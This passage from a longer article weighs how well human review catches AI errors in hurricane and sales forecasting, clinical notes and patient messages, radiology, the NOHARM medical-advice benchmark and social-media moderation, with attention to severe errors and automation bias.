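AI models have since raised the baseline. The US National Hurricane Center first used them in real time in 2025. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found in the *Forecast Verification Report* that the center's official forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks were better than those of every model except Google DeepMind's. DeepMind's model was slightly more accurate than the official forecasts 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it beat them at 48 to 120 hours.

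The result was similar for an extreme storm, Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025. NOAA, the National Hurricane Center's parent agency, judged DeepMind's track forecasts comparable to the official ones or slightly better. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, as of 6 September 2026, the model's average track error for the year was lower than that of the official forecasts and all other public models.

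Picking the most accurate model after a season ends is a little unfair to forecasters, who had to decide beforehand which models to trust. This objection was reasonable in 2025 but is weaker in 2026, after the same model had led for a season. The center's forecasters also use AI models to make the official forecast, and Google's engineers worked closely with the center's scientists to develop DeepMind's model, as Michigan Public (2025) reports. Comparing the official forecast with a model is therefore more like comparing reviewed outputs with one of several drafts than comparing people with a machine.

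Forecasters may still have an advantage in predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots (about 35 mph) within 24 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues use a score that counts misses and false alarms equally:

critical success index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

For 2023 to 2025, official forecasts detected more cases of rapid intensification than the models did, and scored higher on this index. But the center began using AI models only in 2025, so the result doesn't show that forecasters beat DeepMind's AI. The index also covers only storms that intensified rapidly at some point, so it ignores false alarms about other storms and favours forecasts that readily predict rapid intensification.

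Another comparison includes cases where a forecast of rapid intensification turned out to be wrong. In the Atlantic, official forecasts had lower errors than the models at nearly every time range. In the eastern Pacific, official forecasts were among the best up to 36 hours ahead. Some models did better beyond that, but the samples were small.

Even for storm tracks, average errors don't show whether forecasters prevent the worst misses, which is the most important question. The mean official error is higher than the median at every time range because a few forecasts are very far off. To find out, researchers would need to compare, for example, the worst tenth of official errors with the worst tenth of DeepMind's.

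### Language models that adjust forecasts

Language models can now do the planners' job. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, had one revise forecasts of daily ticket sales on a Chinese air route. The agent started from a forecast by TimesFM, a general forecasting model. It looked up holidays and sales from previous years, then edited the dates for which it found evidence. Liao and colleagues compared the result with Prophet, a forecasting program that had the holiday dates, over 126 days that included four holidays. Their figures imply these average errors, in arbitrary units:

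| Forecast | 20 holiday days | 106 other days | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM, unedited | 558 | 204 | 260 |
| TimesFM, edited by the agent | 85 | 205 | 186 |
| Prophet | 342 | 153 | 183 |

The agent cut the holiday error by 85% and left ordinary days almost unchanged. It was still no better than Prophet overall, because it started from a forecast that was worse on ordinary days. However, its mean percentage error was much lower, at 18.9% against Prophet's 27.3%. That measure gives holiday errors extra weight because sales on this route fall during holidays.

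Holidays are an easy kind of exception because their dates are known in advance and the agent can copy last year's pattern. The test covered one route and included no human planners, so it can't show whether people would have done better or whether the agent could handle an unexpected event.

A language model may also adjust too often. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) tested models in a game where players repeatedly decide how much stock to order. In one version, OpenAI's GPT-4o moved its order towards the latest demand 82.5% of the time after its smallest errors and every time after its largest. People in an earlier experiment left their orders unchanged more than 60% of the time, even after large errors. If demand in each round is independent, the latest figure doesn't help predict the next one, and adjusting towards it only adds noise. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may behave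 differently.

People can also mistake random variation for patterns. The 2006 demand study cites experiments in which people did this and adjusted forecasts that they should have left alone. In one, they kept adjusting even though the screen showed that their changes were making the forecasts worse and costing them money.

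## Evidence from clinical review

Clinical researchers can't check a letter to a patient against a known outcome, the way forecasters can check both the computer's forecast and their own against the weather. Instead, they plant errors in drafts or ask experts how much harm a text could do. Few studies grade the same texts before and after review. Most measure only part of what is needed to judge review, such as how many severe errors the AI makes or how many planted errors clinicians catch.

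### Dangerous errors in messages to patients

Many health systems use AI to draft replies to the questions patients send through an online portal. A clinician edits the draft and sends it. Biro and colleagues tested this kind of review in 2025 by planting errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians each reviewed 18 drafts in a simulation. Four drafts had an error:

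- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, and the average physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. One physician caught all four errors. If all four count as severe, the rescue rate was about one third. The rate for the ketoacidosis error, probably the most dangerous of the four, was 25% (five of 20; 95% confidence interval about 9% to 49%).

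Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft without fixing the error. These physicians would have looked attentive in a log of edits. The physicians' impressions were no more reliable, since 75% said afterwards that the drafts were safe to use.

These results give a rescue rate but not the net effect of review. To measure the net effect, graders would also have to check whether physicians introduced errors into the 14 sound drafts. Another group of physicians would have to answer the messages without a draft, to show how many recognise the ketoacidosis when nothing has suggested a stomach bug. The rescue rate in practice could be higher than in the simulation, where physicians may have been less careful because no real patient was at risk. It could also be lower, because more than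 a fifth of the simulation's drafts were faulty and people tend to catch more errors when errors are common.

Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model to respond*, measured how often drafts are dangerous without planted errors. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer 100 invented messages from cancer patients. Six radiation oncologists each answered 26 of the messages themselves, then edited GPT-4's replies to the same messages and judged how safe those drafts were. The oncologists saw a risk of severe harm in 11 of their 156 judgements (7.1%) and a risk of death in one (0.6%). Most of the harmful drafts were wrong or unclear about how urgent the problem was. The physicians considered 58.3% of the drafts fit to send without edits, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that ran the study.

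The 7.1% is the severe-error rate before review. If physicians caught a third of such errors, as in Biro's experiment, review would reduce the number of dangerous drafts from about 71 to 47 per 1,000. This only illustrates the scale of the problem, because the two studies used different messages and errors, and GPT-4 is an old model.

Chen and colleagues had the AI's draft, the edited reply and the reply each physician had written alone, but physicians judged only the draft for harm. Had experts graded all three, the study would have shown how many dangerous drafts the edits made safe, how many errors the edits introduced and whether the physicians would have done better alone.

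The researchers compared the content of the three versions. Edited replies averaged 160 words, close to the drafts' 169 and much longer than the 34-word replies physicians wrote on their own. The drafts were less likely than the physicians' own replies to tell patients to come in, and the edited replies resembled the drafts in overall content. This is worrying because most of the dangerous drafts got the urgency wrong. But a physician could have added "go to the emergency department" to every dangerous draft without changing the overall similarity much.

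Physicians also agreed more with one another after seeing the drafts. Cohen's kappa for the content of their replies rose from 0.10 to 0.52. Greater consistency helps patients when the draft is right, but a wrong draft may lead several physicians to send the same mistake.

### Studies that measure editing instead of harm

Other studies of patient messages measure how much work the drafts save. At Dartmouth College, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared AI drafts with replies written by clinicians. A specially trained language model goes through the clinician's reply sentence by sentence and looks for matching content in the draft. Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. The score combines the two:

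edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On 300 real messages, three small models averaged a precision of 0.07 and a recall of 0.26. Clinicians would have to delete 93% of such a draft and write 74% of their reply themselves. The best training methods raised the average edit-F1 from 0.10 to 0.14.

A safe draft can get a low edit-F1 score, because two good clinicians may write very different replies. Like edit distance, the score doesn't reflect how much each change matters. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a message from a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. The AI's draft attributed the nausea to the drug and suggested a change of diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. Leaving out that question lowers the score as much as leaving out a sentence of encouragement.

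A tail measure can't be calculated from these results, because nobody graded harm and the clinicians wrote their own replies instead of editing the drafts. According to Dartmouth, the team plans to study actual editing time. The researchers have released 100 partly synthetic messages with expert replies, so others could have clinicians review AI drafts for them and grade the results for severity.

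This focus on effort is common. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and notes that they often measure edit distance and message length. A study by Tai-Seale and colleagues, summarised in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, examined 10,679 replies. Physicians with access to AI drafts spent longer reading, took about as long to reply and sent longer messages. A clinic deciding whether to buy the software needs these results, but they don't show how many dangerous errors the physicians caught.

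The more error-prone draft can score better on measures of effort and average quality. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025), residents edited summaries of hospital stays, some drafted by AI and some by physicians. They made over 20% fewer edits to the AI drafts, and senior physicians rated the two kinds of edited summary equal overall. However, the edited AI drafts contained more fabrications, by about one point on a 10-point scale. Most were minor, but an average rating can't show whether any were severe. To find out, graders would have to count the edited summaries that contained a fabrication above a harm threshold.

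### Visit notes and discharge summaries

Studies of AI-drafted visit notes grade severity more often. In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis tried an AI note-writing tool for two months. For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), they graded the errors in 356 of the 7,545 drafts for severity, from 0 to 5. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error graded 4 or 5, such as a wrong dose in the treatment plan or a false statement that the patient had diabetes. Omissions were the most common errors overall, but at grades 4 and 5 there were slightly more fabrications (nine) than omissions (seven).

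The study also shows how a quality score can make severe errors hard to see. For each of four kinds of error (omissions, fabrications, misplaced information and bias), a note earned

1 − 0.2 × severity

so a perfect note scored 4. A note with one wrong dose, graded 4, scores 3.2. So does a note with a trivial error of each kind. The median score was a perfect 4, and only 11 notes scored below 3, which means that at least eight of the 19 notes with a severe error scored 3 or higher.

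The physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unedited. If severe errors were as common in the unedited notes as in the rest, physicians would have signed about 60 of the 7,545 notes with a severe error and no edits. The real number is probably lower, because physicians have more reason to edit a bad draft. The study doesn't link edits to errors, so it gives a severe-error rate for drafts but no rescue rate. The 5.3% severe-error rate may also be too low, since the physicians graded notes from their own visits and could not report errors they had overlooked.

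Grading the signed versions of the same 356 notes would provide the missing half of the comparison. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, argue for also tracking errors after notes are signed. Other clinicians and AI tools copy and summarise signed notes, so a small error can spread through a patient's record. If Sorin and Klang are right, experts who grade a note on its own will underestimate the harm from some errors.

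Other clinical records show the same gap between average quality and severe errors. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a 2026 review, describes rehabilitation discharge summaries that therapists completed in a median of 10 minutes with AI, compared with 23 without it. Reviewers checked 11 of them for safety and found that nine contained at least one error that needed a therapist's attention.

*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward-round records for poisoned patients written by DeepSeek, ChatGPT and physicians. Average harm scores were low for all three groups, but 3.1% of DeepSeek's records (8 of 256) were high-harm, compared with 2.0% of ChatGPT's (5 of 256) and 0.8% of physicians' (2 of 256). The study did not include AI drafts that a physician had reviewed. The paper reports a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.02), but a standard chi-squared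 test on these counts gives p = 0.16, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

### Severe errors that clinicians caught

Clinicians catch dangerous errors in everyday work. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists describe noticing the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft note, although the patient had only been talking about their cancer history. Left in the record, the line could have looked like a cardiologist's treatment recommendation. Calculating a rescue rate would also require knowing how many such errors went unnoticed.

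Surveys have the same limitation, because doctors can report only the errors they found. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of 141 British general practitioners who used ambient AI software said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the notes. About half described the errors as insignificant or minor.

The largest improvement was in notes produced by speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of research on software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This net reduction of 88% is much larger than the rescue rate of about one third in Biro's experiment, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because a net reduction combines rescues with introduced errors, and "clinically significant" covers more than severe errors.

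Transcription errors may also be easier to see. The cardiologists' software turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient was having no fun. A reader would notice these errors but could miss a wrong dose in a fluent sentence, because that sentence looks like the rest of the note.

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025), six physicians wrote discharge notes with the help of AI drafts. An audit of 50 drafts found one that described a splint and a dressing the patient never received. Five of the six physicians removed the fabrication, and the least experienced one left it in. If the error counts as severe, the rescue rate is 83%, but with one error and six readers the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to nearly 100%.

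The audit also found six omissions. The researchers checked them against 36 notes that the same six physicians had written about those cases without AI. In 21 of these notes (58%), the physician had left out the same item. The researchers conclude that the missing details were probably unimportant. With this comparison, evaluators can avoid blaming the AI for omissions that physicians also make. To measure the effect of review, they would also need to know how often physicians restored the missing items when editing the drafts.

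### Errors in radiology reports

Radiologists have done much better than Biro's physicians at finding planted errors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment in which Gertz and colleagues put omissions, insertions, misspellings and left-right confusions into 200 reports. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors and less senior ones found 80.0%. GPT-4 found 82.7%, so a second model did about as well as a typical human reader. It took 3.5 seconds per report and cost $0.03, while the fastest person took 25.1 seconds and cost $0.42.

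The task explains much of the difference. Gertz's readers were proofreading, while Biro's physicians were answering patients and had no particular reason to expect an error. Many of Gertz's errors were also visible in the text itself, but recognising ketoacidosis takes a medical judgement, and the draft already contained the wrong one. The percentages count a misspelling the same as naming the wrong side, although the latter could lead a surgeon to operate on the healthy kidney. Calculating a rescue rate for severe errors would require separate results for each kind of error, and the net effect would also depend on false alarms.

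*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large chest X-ray study that compared reports an AI wrote from the image with reports radiologists wrote alone. Evaluators accepted 70.5% of the AI's reports and 73.3% of the radiologists', and found missed abnormalities in 18.5% of the AI's and 17.8% of the radiologists'. The study provides both baselines but did not test radiologists correcting the AI's reports. Because the error rates are so close, the value of review depends on whether the AI and the radiologists miss the same abnormalities.

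### When wrong advice misleads radiologists

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which describes how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

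When the suggestion was right, all three experience groups chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy was 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

If every wrong category counts as an error, these percentages are enough to compare the radiologists with the AI alone. The AI was right on 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. The other figures below follow from the reported accuracies:

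| Radiologists | Wrong suggestions corrected (of 12) | Right suggestions replaced by wrong answers (of 28) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.4 | 5.7 | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 3.0 | 5.2 | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5.5 | 5.0 | 71% |

Only the very experienced radiologists scored above the AI's 70%, which is what someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored, and they did so only slightly. The two less experienced groups scored below 70% because a typical radiologist in them rejected five or six correct suggestions and corrected only two or three wrong ones. People who cite the experiment usually focus on the wrong suggestions that radiologists failed to correct rather than the correct ones they rejected.

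These results don't show how much harm the errors would have done. Choosing a neighbouring category may change little, while calling a cancer benign could be fatal. A tail measure would count the cancers that radiologists dismissed. The radiologists also saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so nobody can tell how many of the 12 mammograms they would have got right alone.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the researchers simulated the AI. They also chose its 30% error rate. The experiment is still good evidence that even very experienced radiologists can follow wrong advice, but it doesn't show how often they do with the tools hospitals use now.

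A more recent mammography study examined a clearly severe error, an AI's failure to flag a cancer. When this happened, the typical radiologist's sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Radiologists therefore caught about 39% of the cancers the AI missed. They also spent less time looking at those cancers. To judge the whole system, we would need to know how many cancers the AI misses and how many extra ones radiologists find because of it.

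An AI can also lead people to see disease that isn't there. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers assess 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Because the same people read the same scans both ways, the experiment directly measures cases in which the AI led a reader to misjudge a scan they would otherwise have judged correctly. The severity of these errors depends on what they lead to, since a second scan does little harm but unnecessary brain surgery could do a great deal.

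### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Most of these experiments took place in simulations. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied real consultations at 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinicians wrote their notes, then pressed a button for advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They could revise their plan or ignore the advice. A panel of physicians later examined 1,469 consultations from 2024.

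In this arrangement, the AI checks the clinician's work and the clinician checks the AI's advice. The panel found harmful advice in 115 consultations (7.8%). In 48 of these, the clinician did not act on it, which gives a rescue rate of 42%. In one, the clinician overrode unsafe advice, made the correct diagnosis and referred the patient. The study also counted how often the AI's advice reduced a risk that was already in the clinician's notes:

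| Effect on the final record | Fully | Partly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice reduced a risk in the clinician's notes | 67 | 51 | 118 |
| Clinician adopted harmful AI advice | 25 | 42 | 67 |

Clinicians introduced another 13 risks without prompting from the AI. When every case is counted equally, the advice reduced more risks than it added. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

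Agweyu and colleagues are concerned that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice, while the AI's advice reduced only 22% of the risks in the original notes. The 58% figure may make the clinicians' judgement look worse than it was. An audit of the most serious cases found that most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who then changed nothing may have been counted as adopting harmful advice, although the mistake predated the AI's advice.

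The study reports more of the data needed for a tail-weighted metric than most studies do, including harmful advice that clinicians rejected and risks that they introduced. But it doesn't separate rescues by severity. The panel had major concerns about 37 of the 115 harmful outputs and minor concerns about the rest, so a rescue rate for severe errors would cover only those 37. Even that number is uncertain, because one panel member accounted for 10 of them. The original notes also can't serve as a comparison group of clinicians without AI, because clinicians may have asked for advice mainly on harder cases and might have revised their notes anyway.

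### How NOHARM grades medical advice

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) introduced the NOHARM benchmark in *First, do NOHARM* to measure severe errors in medical advice, and have since expanded it, most recently with models from 2026. They started with 100 real cases, across 10 specialties, in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for written advice. They made 10 variants of each case by changing details that should not affect the answer, for a total of 1,100 items.

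For each case, the researchers listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a particular test or starting a drug. The full list has 4,249 actions. Three physicians independently rated every action from 1 to 9 according to whether its benefits outweigh its harms:

| Rating | Meaning | Error | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9 | The doctor should do it | Leaving it out | Mild, moderate, severe |
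| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None | – |
| 3, 2, 1 | The doctor should not do it | Recommending it | Mild, moderate, severe |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe; otherwise it drops to a lower level. This reduces false alarms among severe errors, but it also lets one physician overrule two who rated the error severe.

An AI grader matches each model's advice to the list. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (kappa of 0.80 against 0.78). Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the grader is strict and often counts an action as missing when the advice only implies it.

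Among 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of severe errors. For comparison, a doctor who did nothing would make a severe error in 37% of cases, the share with at least one action that all three physicians considered critical.

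Wu and colleagues caution that the rates, though a direct measure of the tail, do not show how often patients would be harmed. A physician who asks for a second opinion may already have ordered the critical test that the AI omitted. The high share of omissions still matters for human review, because a reviewer can strike out a dangerous drug just by reading what the AI has written, but to notice a missing test they have to work out for themselves what the patient needs.

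Wu and colleagues also tested AI models as reviewers. In some setups, a model revised its own answer or another model's, and in others it combined several independent answers. Review did not always help, and the gains depended on a strong model doing the final revision. Reviewing another model's answer beat self-review by 2.6 percentage points on average, which suggests that models from different companies make partly different errors.

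Those gains are in a severity-weighted F1 score, which combines how much of the appropriate care a plan includes with how much of the plan is appropriate. Mild, moderate and severe items have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case calls for one severe item, two moderate ones and five mild ones, for a total weight of 45. A plan with only the severe item covers 24/45, or 53%, of the appropriate care, which is more than the 47% covered by a plan with the other seven items.

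The score penalises severe errors heavily, but it is still an average, so three moderate improvements can offset one new severe error. Wu and colleagues chose the weights to keep rankings stable, as Freitag and colleagues did for translation, not to measure harm. Judging the AI reviewers by the tail would require comparing the severe-error rate before and after each revision and counting the severe errors the reviewing model added.

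### The NOHARM trial with 101 physicians

In a randomised trial, 101 American generalist physicians wrote treatment plans for the same 100 cases. Each physician did two cases with conventional resources such as internet searches, two with a chat assistant running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including AI, for a total of 202 plans per arm. Because the models had answered the same cases, the researchers could also compare the physicians with AI alone.

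Physicians scored significantly higher in both arms that allowed AI than with conventional resources. Physicians who used AI still scored below the best models alone, so the trial found augmentation but not synergy.

Chat records suggest that physicians who used the assistant lost points mainly because they ignored its suggestions. They sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case and often left its good recommendations out of their plans. Their plans combined with all of its recommendations would have scored higher than either alone, so the physicians evidently knew things the assistant had not mentioned.

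Adding everything would probably have reduced the number of severe errors, since most severe errors on NOHARM are omissions, but this can't be confirmed from the trial's main results, which are F1 scores. It still might not be the best policy for severe errors, because it would also add any dangerous advice.

The researchers could calculate a severe-error rate for each arm from the existing grades. They could also compare each plan with the assistant's advice for that case, and count the dangerous recommendations physicians rejected and the critical actions they dropped. This would still differ somewhat from testing review, because the physicians asked questions in a chat and wrote their own plans instead of correcting a finished draft.

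The trial would also be small for that purpose. If 10% of plans had a severe error without AI and 5% had one with it, a study comparing two independent groups would need about 435 plans in each for an 80% chance of a significant result, more than twice as many as the trial had. The number may be somewhat lower when each physician works in all three arms. A trial large enough to show that AI improves physicians' average score can therefore be too small to show whether it halves their severe errors.

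## Evidence from content moderation

Social media platforms use AI to decide which posts and accounts break their rules, and people review some of these decisions. The AI's decision is the draft, and the decision that takes effect is the reviewed output. *HateBuffer* (2025), a study of moderators' wellbeing, describes how platforms such as YouTube and Spotify sort comments into groups like "public", "held for review" and "likely spam", and leave the ambiguous ones to people.

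People may now decide only a small share of cases. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who all work at Meta, write in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that automated systems decide essentially everything within their scope unless the law requires a person to decide, and that human work has shifted to measuring how well those systems perform.

### Two kinds of severe error

*Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation software, calls leaving up dangerous content under-moderation and taking down harmless content over-moderation. Both can do serious harm. The *Transparency Report* (2026) from Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears users' disputes with platforms, describes hundreds of complaints about racist comments on Instagram after a football match, many comparing Black players to monkeys. It also notes that people who lose an account can lose friends, memories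 and income.

An invented example shows how overall accuracy can hide severe errors. An AI makes 100,000 decisions with 99.8% accuracy, so 200 are wrong. It leaves up 80 spam posts and 10 threats of violence, removes 100 harmless posts and wrongly suspends 10 accounts. The threats and the suspensions count as severe errors. Each spam post that stays up gets 1,000 views, and each threat gets 500. Team A then removes 70 of the spam posts, while Team B removes eight of the threats and restores eight of the accounts.

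| | No review | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.80% | 99.87% | 99.82% |
| Severe errors | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Views of rule-breaking posts | 85,000 | 15,000 | 81,000 |
| The same, with a threat counted 50 times | 330,000 | 260,000 | 130,000 |

Team A has the higher accuracy, although it corrects no severe errors. Weighting by views makes its lead much larger, because spam reaches more people than threats do. Team B moves ahead only when a view of a threat counts for more than 17.5 views of spam. Views are a reasonable weight for content that does more harm the more people see it, such as a scam, but a poor one for a threat, which may have only one viewer.

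The last two rows leave out the suspended accounts, because a post that nobody can see gets no views. A platform that judged its moderators only by views of harmful content would not credit them for restoring an account or penalize them for wrongly suspending one.

### Scoring a classifier and its moderators together

Before language models took over much of this work, platforms relied on smaller classifiers that gave each comment a probability of being toxic. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, worked out how to score such a classifier and its moderators as one system. Moderators have time for only a share α of the comments. The classifier ranks all the comments, sends the top share to a moderator and decides the rest itself. Then

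joint accuracy = classifier's accuracy + α × review efficiency

Review efficiency is the share of reviewed comments that the classifier would have got wrong. If the classifier is right 96% of the time, moderators check 1% of comments, and the classifier would have got half of those wrong, joint accuracy is 96.5%.

The formula assumes that moderators are always right. Every wrong decision they see becomes a correct one, and they never spoil a right one. Kivlichan and colleagues call this a simplification and recommend tests with real moderators. If moderators correct a share h of the wrong decisions they see and spoil a share s of the right ones, the gain is instead

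α × [h × review efficiency − s × (1 − review efficiency)]

With h at 80% and s at 10%, the gain in the example shrinks from 0.5 to 0.35 percentage points. At the same rates, review would slightly lower accuracy if the classifier were wrong about only 10% of the reviewed comments.

Kivlichan and colleagues compared two ways to choose which comments moderators check first. One starts with the comments that have the highest probability p of being toxic, and the other with the most uncertain, scored by p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0.5. They trained classifiers on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and tested them on comments from about 50 news sites, with moderators checking between 0.1% and 20% of the comments.

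Sending the uncertain comments to human reviewers raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. The AUROC of the whole system, which is the probability that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, rose by only about 0.01. On the Wikipedia comments, this was still a larger gain than any change of classifier produced.

The two rankings also help catch different errors. The classifier would remove most of the comments that look most toxic, so moderators who see only those can prevent wrongful removals but will rarely find abuse that the classifier missed. Uncertain comments include both kinds of error. Neither ranking helps with a threat in new slang that the classifier scores as harmless with high confidence. Kivlichan and colleagues also warn that the classifier can confidently score harmless comments as toxic, such as those that reclaim a slur or argue against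 hate speech.

In one content moderation study, the standard classifier's accuracy rose from 92.3% on Wikipedia comments to 96.3% on news comments, even though its AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.78. Accuracy probably rose because toxic comments were rarer on the news sites, at about 2.5% compared with 9.6% on Wikipedia. A classifier that called every news comment harmless would have been right about 97.5% of the time.

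### Language models as moderators

The trade-off between the two kinds of error remains with language models. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested older classifiers and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on tweets in several languages. In every language, full automation would have either removed large amounts of harmless content or missed much of the hate speech. GPT-5.1 could find most of the hate speech only by also flagging a great many harmless tweets. The researchers gave GPT-5.1 no examples to learn from, and newer models may do better.

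The older classifiers still ranked hateful tweets near the top of their lists, so the study simulated moderators who worked down a list ordered by predicted hatefulness and by each tweet's engagement in its first ten minutes. About 1,000 moderators could greatly reduce people's exposure to hate in German, but Arabic would need at least ten times as many. The study concludes that platforms could prevent most engagement with hate for less than the maximum regulatory fines. Ordering tweets this way is a good use of limited time if harm grows with the audience, but it would put a threat that only its target reads near the bottom of the list.

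*AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared how well AI models and professional reviewers identified videos that advertisers would want to avoid. The professionals had the higher F1 score in every category, though Google's Gemini models found at least as many of the relevant videos in two of them. An advertiser might prefer Gemini there if missing a violation is much worse than a false alarm. The study did not test people reviewing a model's decisions.

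*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) adapts Kivlichan's approach to language models. A second, smaller model uses signals in the language model's output to predict whether its decision is wrong, and sends the case to a human reviewer if review costs less than risking the mistake. This lowered total costs more than existing uncertainty measures did. The result depends on the cost assigned to each kind of mistake, so a platform that assigns the same cost to a missed threat as to missed spam will send too few possible threats for human review.

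### What platforms report

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. The first reports in a common format cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures. Precision is the share of the system's removals that were right, and recall is the share of rule-breaking content that it caught:

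| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's system had much higher accuracy than Snapchat's, but it missed almost half of the rule-breaking content, while Snapchat's missed 5%. If YouTube's three figures all describe the same items, about 1.1% of those items broke the rules, and a system that removed nothing would have had the same accuracy of 98.9%. YouTube's recall of 0.15% is so low that it may have been calculated in an unusual way. The platforms may also have used different kinds of samples, so the table is better evidence about accuracy as a measure than about which platform moderates best.

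Even with high precision, moderation can also wrongly restrict many people. Facebook reported taking about 172 million actions on its own initiative in those six months to enforce its terms. If 96% precision applied to all of them, nearly seven million would have been wrong. The figures don't show how many of those errors led to lost accounts and how many affected only minor posts.

Platforms had to break the figures down by language, which could reveal whether a system works well in English but badly in Slovak. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither.

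Outsiders also cannot use the public records to compare people with AI. Platforms must file a record of each restriction in an EU database and note whether they automated the decision. Trujillo and colleagues found that X marked nearly all its decisions as not automated, although it made them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their summary reports but marked no decision in the database as fully automated.

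Some platforms also estimate prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. They draw a random sample of views and have people label what each viewer saw. Unlike a count of removals, the estimate includes content the platform missed. In the invented example, Team A would cut prevalence by 82% and Team B by 5%.

Prevalence has the same weaknesses as any measure based on views, and it is also imprecise for the rarest and worst content. If a sample of 10,000 views contains no terrorist material, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03% by the rule of three. On a platform with a billion daily views, that rate would mean 300,000 views of terrorist material a day.

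### What appeals can show

A successful appeal is one of the few public signs that a moderation decision was wrong. Users have appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms under the Digital Services Act, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

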